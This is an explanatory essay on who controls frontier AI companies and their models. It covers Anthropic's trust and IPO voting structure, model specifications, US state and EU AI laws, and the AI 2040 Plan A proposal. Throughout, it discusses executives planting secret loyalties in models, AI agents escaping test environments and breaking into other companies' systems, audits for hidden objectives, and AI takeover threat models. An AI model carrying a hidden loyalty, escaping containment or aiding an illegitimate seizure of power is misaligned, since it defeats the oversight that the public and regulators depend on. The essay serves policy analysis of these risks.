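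Stock exchanges normally require listed companies to have an independent nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. KSL reports that Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power to elect directors is meant to keep the company's leaders accountable, but it has also made it possible for one of them to help decide whether the trust's choice goes to a staff vote.

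There is a reasonable case for the rule. Five trustees who choose their own successors could also act badly, and nobody elected them either. If they tried to take over the company for their own purposes, employees could resist. Whether the rule makes a seizure of power more or less likely depends on whom the employees trust, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees trusted their chief executive more than the people overseeing him.

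### How the trust's own powers can change

When Anthropic announced the trust, it called it an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes. Trustees and directors could make most adjustments by agreement. A "failsafe" also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats on the board.

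Critics thought this might make the trust useless. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked, and that outsiders could not check because the company had not published the trust's governing agreement. According to loops, that agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, as was a second one that may commit the trust to appointing directors in certain ways. Later that month, a few days before the company filed its plans with regulators, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's rules as largely hidden.

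The share offering may have changed who could use a provision like the failsafe. If a rule required 75 percent of all general votes, the founders, with 50.1 percent, could block any change by themselves and could pass one with the support of half the remaining votes. If the rule left out the founders' special share, large holders of ordinary stock would have most of the power. According to Stokel-Walker, changing the structure now requires substantial agreement among several parties. That makes the trust hard to abolish on a whim, but the founders are among those parties whether or not their special share counts.

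### What Anthropic has promised about itself

Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists AI companies among those who might use powerful AI to seize control. He ranks them behind several kinds of government and admits that this is awkward for a chief executive to write. The companies own large data centres, have the best models, know most about how to use them, and in some cases have millions of daily users. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is adequate to guard against this risk. He suggests that companies could publicly commit not to stockpile weapons, not to let one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda.

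A commitment of this kind would rule out much of what Kastner's executive does, but its value depends on who can withdraw it. In February, for example, Anthropic withdrew the unilateral part of an earlier commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on.

That may well be correct as a judgement about competition. It also shows that Anthropic's leaders could revise a promise made to restrain them when circumstances changed. Circumstances would also change in a seizure of power, and the leaders themselves would decide whether the promise still made sense. A commitment written into the company's charter, with a veto for the trust, would be harder to drop.

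On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. They accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing partly supports them. He says Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic also responds to demands for restraint in the filing, saying it will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but that any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. Neither side says much about who would command the AI if the plan succeeded.

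### What the specifications say about taking power

Both companies' model specifications address the misuse of power, in different ways. Askell and colleagues list a few things that Claude must never do, whatever its instructions. One is helping any person or group try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its armed forces or its economy. They want Claude to refuse even if Anthropic asks, and they compare it to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

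OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, lists principles that the company says it will uphold wherever it deploys its models. OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. These principles overlap a good deal with Anthropic's text, but they are mainly a promise by OpenAI about how people may use its models. Anthropic's text also includes instructions for what the model should do if the developer breaks its promise.

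Claude's absolute prohibition applies to flagrant cases, where the model knows or strongly suspects what it is being asked to do. Claude should refuse if an executive asks it to train a successor secretly loyal to him. Most of what happens later in Kastner's story is less obvious. Drafting a speech, suggesting a post or choosing which news to promote looks like ordinary work, and Claude would have to judge from context whether it was helping someone escape accountability. A different copy might handle each task, so that none sees the pattern.

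If Anthropic's official processes were engaged in extreme misconduct, Askell and colleagues want Claude to stop helping and become passive. They do not want it to deceive anyone, sabotage the work or resist retraining even then, because those actions would be dangerous if Claude were wrong about the misconduct. The leaders could therefore respond to a refusal by retraining the model, though this would take time and would probably involve engineers, who might ask why.

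The companies write, interpret and revise these texts themselves, and Anthropic has not said who must approve a change to Claude's constitution. Publication offers some protection, since readers would quickly notice if the sentence about refusing Anthropic disappeared. However, the constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline models, which everyone can use, so the strongest published safeguard does not apply to the insider-only models that the scenarios depend on.

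### Forethought's advice and the companies' practice

Forethought advises developers to put a ban on coups in the specification, limit what any insider can do with powerful models, test those models for hidden loyalties, and share advanced capabilities with several independent groups.

Limits on access are only useful if they bind the chief executive. OpenAI's memorandum with California covers appointments, safety procedures and releases, and Anthropic's share classes cover votes. Neither determines who may use an unreleased model, or whether anyone reads the logs when the chief executive uses one. Askell and colleagues say Anthropic has internal mechanisms meant to stop its own official channels from training or using Claude harmfully, and the company says it wants to make them easier for outsiders to trust. There is no public description of these mechanisms, so outsiders can't tell whether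 they would stop Amodei or only junior staff.

Audits have progressed further, though mostly in research. In an Anthropic experiment, auditors who had the training data were able to find a deliberately hidden objective. A regular audit for loyalty to the company's own leaders would also need auditors whom those leaders couldn't dismiss and whose results went to someone else. At Anthropic, the results could go to the board's safety and risk committee, which KSL says consists of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Narasimhan, and loops infers that it appointed Liddell as well. Evaluators who reported directly to these two would not depend on the chief executive to pass on bad news.

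The companies come closest to following the advice in how they share capabilities. Anthropic shared the capabilities of its model Mythos, and both companies sell strong models to the public. They still keep stronger models to themselves for a period that they choose.

Most of the safeguards the companies announced in 2026 guard against the AI. After one of its research models gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused training its most capable models for eleven days. It now trains them without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are sensible measures against a system that is trying to escape, but they do nothing about one that is obeying the person who would give the order to halt. OpenAI also introduced a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, which could help against a bad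 leader if the reviewers asked who would get access and could refuse approval. Anthropic's plan to place outside evaluators inside the company might work against either danger, because the evaluators could notice misconduct by people as well as models.

The difference in emphasis is understandable, since models broke out of test environments in 2026 and no chief executive is known to have planted a loyalty in a model. Managers also find it easier to approve a safeguard against a machine than one against themselves. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trust. The company plans to publish a report every year, which would give the trustees a regular opportunity to tell the public if they think the leaders are accepting too few limits.

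### Employees as a check

Employees know things that directors and trustees don't. In AI 2027 a researcher leaks a memo to the press, and without that leak there would be no Oversight Committee. Employees can also refuse orders, and a company that needs them has to listen.

Employees' power can work in a leader's favour, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. Staff had good reasons to want Altman back, including their jobs and the value of their shares, and the board had given them no evidence against him. Employees who are loyal to a founder, or who own a lot of stock, may be slow to believe that he is dangerous. Anthropic's new class of employee shares gives staff a formal role for the first time. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes them as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. But the company's managers decide whom to hire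 and dismiss, so over the years they also influence who holds these votes.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. The protest was large and public, but it relied on the government to act. Resignations also attract attention. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left after calling the company's culture "broken". In October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff at the leading companies to leave. If many did, the companies would lose valuable people and some prestige. They would also lose the employees most likely to notice a suspicious training run, and an executive with something to hide might welcome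 that.

A secret is much more likely to get out when more people are involved. Suppose a plot needs 20 employees, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 88 percent. If the plot needs only two employees, the chance falls to 19 percent. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code and leads about a quarter of its research, so the number of people who have to know about any given project is probably falling.

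AIs could in principle take over the role of employees who would have objected. If every copy of a model refused to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, a plotter would face a workforce more principled than any human one. But copies of one model are likely to all refuse or all comply, so someone could remove every objection at once by retraining the model or swapping it for a helpful-only version.

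A model that refuses an order may not tell anyone else about it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now, because they don't yet trust its judgement and a mistaken accusation could do serious harm. Claude can tell the person who gives an order that it objects, and can raise concerns inside the company where it has a channel. Tom Davidson proposes that AIs report suspicious activity to several powerful people, which would solve much of this problem without AIs contacting the press. At Anthropic those people could include the trustees, who would then learn of a chief executive's request from the AI that had refused it.

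## Who can check the company from outside: current laws and the Plan A proposal

Directors, trustees and employees can lose a dispute with a chief executive, or never learn of a reason for one. People outside the company may still be able to find out and step in. By December 2026, three American states had passed laws on the most powerful AI models, though two of the laws take effect only on 1 January 2027. The European Commission had also gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act. A good test of each rule is whether it would reveal that an executive had made an unreleased model personally loyal to him or her, as Kastner's is in August 2027.

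### Three state laws with a common design

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, these are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

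The amended version of New York's RAISE Act repeats much of this word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the companies' reports (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois modelled its SB 315 on both laws (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026) and added a yearly outside audit. DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging national standard for what developers must disclose.

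| Law | Who is covered | Main disclosures | Models used only inside the company | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, reports on new releases, incidents within 15 days | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers whose models have some connection to the state | The same, but incidents within 72 hours, plus a statement of major owners | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
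| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incidents within 72 hours, an outside audit from 2028 | Regular risk summaries for the state emergency agency | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessments and serious incidents | Uncertain, since most duties depend on the model being on the market | Up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

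The American fines are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes. A fine of that amount would hardly deter someone who expected to control a government, though it might embarrass an ordinary business.

### Rules about accidents and rules about command

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York uses the same definition, and a version of the Illinois bill published by the Illinois General Assembly has the same thresholds.

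The three laws cover accidents and dangerous capabilities. None directly regulates command of the most capable model, which includes who may give it orders, who may change its goals, and who reads the record of what it was told.

The definition even leaves out part of the danger from an obedient model. An executive who tells a model to break into a rival's computers is supervising it, so the attack arguably doesn't count as happening without human oversight. Quiet entrenchment fits even less well, because it happens gradually and doesn't have to kill anyone.

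### Would the state laws expose the executive?

A company has to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, but the laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the company would never have to publish a report on the private helpful-only model that Kastner's executive consults.

The confidential risk summaries cover internal use and are the main way these laws reach unreleased models. Illinois requires them too (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). However, the company does the assessment itself and submits only a summary. If the executive has hidden the plan from the staff who write the summary, they will unknowingly leave it out. California also lets a company choose another reasonable schedule for submitting summaries, whereas New York's office has to agree to one.

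Another provision comes closer to covering the plot. A company's framework must say how it protects the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that determine their behaviour, from unauthorised changes by insiders as well as outsiders. But the company decides which changes are authorised. No state requires the framework to say that nobody, including the chief executive, may alter a model's training alone. If a company's framework did say that, Kastner's executive would break the law by giving his order.

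Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that deceived the safety team on the chief executive's behalf might qualify, since the developer is the company, not its chief executive. But California's 15-day reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident, and the chief executive, the only person there who knows about it, has a strong reason not to report it.

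Under the Illinois law, the auditor must be independent and the public gets a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's section on frameworks, so the audit can only be as thorough as the company's framework. If the framework doesn't promise to test for loyalty to the company's leaders, the company could pass with a secretly loyal model in its data centre. The first audits aren't due until 2028, after the executive in the scenario has acted.

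SB 53's protection for whistleblowers seems more useful. It covers employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents and report a serious danger or a violation to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. This is the only part of the act that clearly addresses misconduct by the company's leaders. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois also has confidential channels and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. Whistleblower protections don't help if AIs do the work and no employee knows about it.

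New York requires the company to disclose its major owners. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, but a publicly traded company must name only those with 50 percent or more. Anthropic became subject to the higher threshold when it went public in November. Its founders control 50.1 percent of the votes but only about a tenth of the equity, and the act doesn't make clear whether votes alone count as an ownership interest. Ownership is related to who commands the company's AI, but even a complete list of owners wouldn't show who can retrain its models.

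So the state laws would probably not reveal the loyalty. If someone else revealed it, prosecutors could use the laws' ban on materially misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

### What the European Commission can inspect

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Because the Commission can examine a model itself, it doesn't have to rely on the company's description.

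Such an inspector would probably need the training data as well as the model to find a hidden loyalty. The inspector would also have to examine the right model, but the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and the executive's private model isn't for sale. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers even the tests in which AI agents broke out and attacked other companies in 2026. If they are right, a company could keep its most dangerous model outside the Act by continuing to call it research.

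The threat of losing European customers also works only while the company needs them. Every leading developer needed them in 2026, but a company would need them less if its AI could earn money in other ways or if the company had the American government's backing.

### How soon outsiders acted in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR published a short independent investigation in August. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

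The first lawsuit by a state came about four months after the event, and a formal European investigation would come at about five months. That is fairly quick for a government, but the event was conspicuous, and both developers had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests. The event also had a victim outside the company, whereas a secret loyalty might have no victim for years.

Even if someone had reported Kastner's executive on the day he gave his order, a response that took four months would have come in December 2027. By about that time, Agent-4 is building its successor and passing the loyalty on to it. Investigators would need the power to stop that work immediately, while they checked whether the report was true.

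### Advice to governments, and Amodei's plan

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* addresses who commands AI more directly than existing laws do. It recommends that governments require developers to adopt its safeguards, including limits on what insiders can do with powerful models and tests for hidden loyalties. It also recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, so that officials who answer to the president are not the only ones able to check a company. Under its proposals, governments would buy military AI from several providers, make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid merging AI development into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

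Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law for the leading developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

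The waiting period could help against a secret loyalty by giving the evaluators a chance to examine an AI before it passed the loyalty to its successor. They would have to look for loyalty as well as for bioweapons and escape attempts, and would need the training data and records of the instructions people gave the AIs. The executive would also have to be unable to send them away, so a legal right to be there would be stronger than the voluntary arrangement Anthropic has announced, which the company can end.

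### The agreement at the centre of Plan A

In July 2026 the group behind AI 2027 published a much more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Like AI 2027, the plan is written as a story. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), Thomas Larsen led the work with five co-authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, and they wrote a scenario because many policies turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

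In the story, companies would fully automate AI research in 2030 if nobody intervened. In 2029 the American president proposes a joint slowdown to China, which accepts because it is losing the race and its leaders fear social disruption and uncontrollable AI. So that neither side has to trust the other, owners of large data centres declare their chips and each country inspects the other's sites. All new training stops for the rest of the year, but existing models can keep running on machines fitted with devices that detect training. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power, and most other countries have joined.

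Training resumes in 2030 under four principles:

- The countries slow development whenever they need more time to be confident that it is safe.
- Companies make almost all their AI research public, although customers' use of the models stays private.
- Many companies in several countries can catch up with the leaders.
- Progress depends more on large data centres than on new algorithms, because a country can switch off a data centre but can't take back a published idea.

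To support the last principle, America builds new data centres in Mongolia and China builds new ones in Canada, where the other country could destroy them if the agreement collapsed. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and the countries pause there to work on alignment. They start moving cautiously towards superintelligence in 2040.

### How Plan A would prevent rule by one company

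The slowdown does much to keep the companies' AIs close in capability, because no company may use automated research to pull far ahead. Published research narrows the gaps further, since a rival can copy any method that works. By the early 2030s dozens of companies have comparable AI, so a chief executive who tried to use one company's AI to take over would face opponents with AIs about as good.

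Publishing the research also answers the test question better than any current law. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that publication would prevent secret loyalties. He compares it to the ingredients list on food, which lets people check a claim they would otherwise have to take on trust. If a study found that Claude favoured Anthropic, anyone could examine how the company had trained it and judge whether the bias was deliberate, and rival companies would have the skill and motive to do so.

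Under Plan A, an executive could still use harmless-looking training data to give an AI a hidden loyalty, but thousands of strangers, including the executive's competitors, would have to miss it when they inspected the data. AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the plan also has AIs from different companies and countries watch one another.

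Plan A is weaker against an executive who doesn't need an AI with special loyalty to them. The use of finished models stays private, so someone with an obedient system could ask it for political strategy without anyone else seeing the request. To counter this, Plan A relies on other people having equally good advice.

Plan A might also come too late. Kokotajlo's own median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated is the end of 2028, before the president in the story proposes the deal. A loyalty planted before then could already be in the systems that help design the inspections.

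*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR employee, calls complete openness "a very tall order" because governments would have to force very powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets. It predicts a more limited system based on outside auditors. Kokotajlo would be very happy with several independent auditors who could check the companies' answers against the original records. But the public would have to trust the auditors to be competent and to resist pressure from companies and governments, and the auditors couldn't discuss most of what they saw with other experts. Much of the evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic is redacted, so it gives some idea of what this would be like.

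### What the authors expect from less ambitious plans

The scenario also outlines alternatives to Plan A. Under Plan D, the companies race at nearly full speed. Under Plan C, the leading company spends part of its lead on safety, and a stronger version adds national regulation. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time. Under Plan S, governments halt frontier AI progress for at least several years.

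Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, estimated how each would turn out if a government attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto reports all the figures in the table except those in the last column. That column divides the chance of a great future by the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, which gives a rough idea of how often things go very well when AI does not take over.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Great future if AI does not take over |
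|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 58% |
| B: sabotage China | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| C with national regulation | 45% | 25% | 56% |
| C: spend the lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 40% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The last column is even rougher, and it covers every way of missing a great future, including wars and bad decisions as well as concentrated power. But it implies that keeping control of AI is only about half the problem. Even under Plan A, Lifland thinks a future without AI takeover has roughly a 40% chance of falling short of a great one.

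In the Plan B scenario, the government merges the main American AI laboratories into one project that the president ultimately controls. In Plan C, the companies resume automated research after a short pause. For this scenario, the paper refers readers to the slowdown ending of AI 2027, where a committee rules. In Plan D, the leading companies stay in place and their AIs are brought into government and the armed forces.

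The authors think Plan D is the most likely, with estimates between 25 and 50 percent. Hamamoto reports that their estimates for Plan A run from 3 to 15 percent, while Kokotajlo gave a range of 5 to 20 percent in the July interview. Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford evaluators and long safety reports, but a small rival might not. If regulation drove out competitors, it would make it more likely that one company ends up with no equals.

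The state laws partly avoid this by placing their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Amodei's plan also applies to leading developers, but a government power to block training is easier to misuse. A well-connected company could persuade officials that its own training run was safe and its rival's was not. Public criteria, a right of appeal, and evaluators the industry didn't choose would help.

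Plan A is less open to the accusation because it would make the leading companies publish the methods that keep them ahead. Kokotajlo expects them to dislike it, so their lobbying is more likely to defeat the plan, or turn it into something like Plan C, than to get it adopted.

### The cost of delay

A slower pace means people wait longer for cures and higher incomes. Alexander acknowledges that blocking technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, but argues that Plan A is slow only compared with an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. In Plan A's economic model, American output grows by about 50 percent in 2032. If that is roughly right, most of the benefits still arrive. If AI turns out to be less transformative, there will have been less reason to slow down, and Alexander concedes that he would then be wrong about everything.

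Delay could also make the agreement fail. Alexander points out that New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. He also reports AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could fail to find about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Better hardware would gradually make such projects easier to hide. He therefore wants governments to use the time for alignment research and finish within a decade or two.

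Published research makes this problem worse. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that complete openness is nearly the opposite of protecting AI from hackers, and that nobody can reverse it if it proves to be a mistake. Plan A does keep model weights secret, so a thief would know how to build the system but would not have the system itself. A secret project with enough chips could still use the published research to build its own.

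In a discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, one reader proposed restricting advanced knowledge to vetted researchers, with American and Chinese officials always present in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know how to build a very efficient superintelligence and could each run one in secret. The restriction might keep the knowledge from terrorists and small companies, but the public would have to trust the two governments not to misuse it.

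### When command moves from the company to the state

A government strong enough to stop a company can also take it over. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a takeover is the obvious political response to unpopular and powerful AI companies, since presidential candidates would compete to offer the simplest solution and the Defense Production Act could supply the authority. The reader says the project overlooked this option, but Plan B includes a version of it as something to avoid. The project doesn't show, however, why a president with the power to impose Plan A would settle for less control than Plan B offers.

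Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes how remedies for two dangers can conflict. Restricting access to powerful models helps against some disasters, but preventing concentrated power calls for spreading the models widely.

Current laws offer little protection here. California and New York both exclude the lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A company that began working mainly for the military might therefore face fewer outside checks just as its AI became more useful for a coup. A president could also abuse the power to block training that Amodei proposes, by approving only the company that agreed to make its models personally loyal to the president.

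To guard against this danger, Forethought advises keeping expertise in the legislature and buying from several providers. Plan A adds public access to the research, so that a government would struggle to have a secret loyalty to its own leader built into the AI. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, without a single world regulator, and the other countries can see what it is doing.

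Foreign inspectors may be the most unusual safeguard. An American president can dismiss American inspectors but not Chinese ones, who might notice a training run that made American AIs loyal to the president. But their job would be to protect China, not American democracy, so they might say nothing and use the information as leverage. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement contains no procedures for making decisions. If a president were accused of cheating, it would be unclear who had the authority to decide whether the accusation was true.

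Kokotajlo does not think openness would be enough to stop a president determined to become a dictator. He would also give people honest AI advisers, ban superhumanly persuasive AI, and pay every citizen a share of the wealth that AI creates. But in the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, so most would depend on the government for their income. He also expects reliable lie detectors, which voters could use to question politicians about their plans, or a ruler could use to find disloyal officials.

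In Alexander's account, by 2040 governments hand the most dangerous powers to AIs once they have good evidence that those AIs are aligned. Elected leaders still make everyday policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Such an AI would be a check that no leader could bribe or dismiss, but it would also have to be protected from anyone who wanted to retrain it, even for good reasons.
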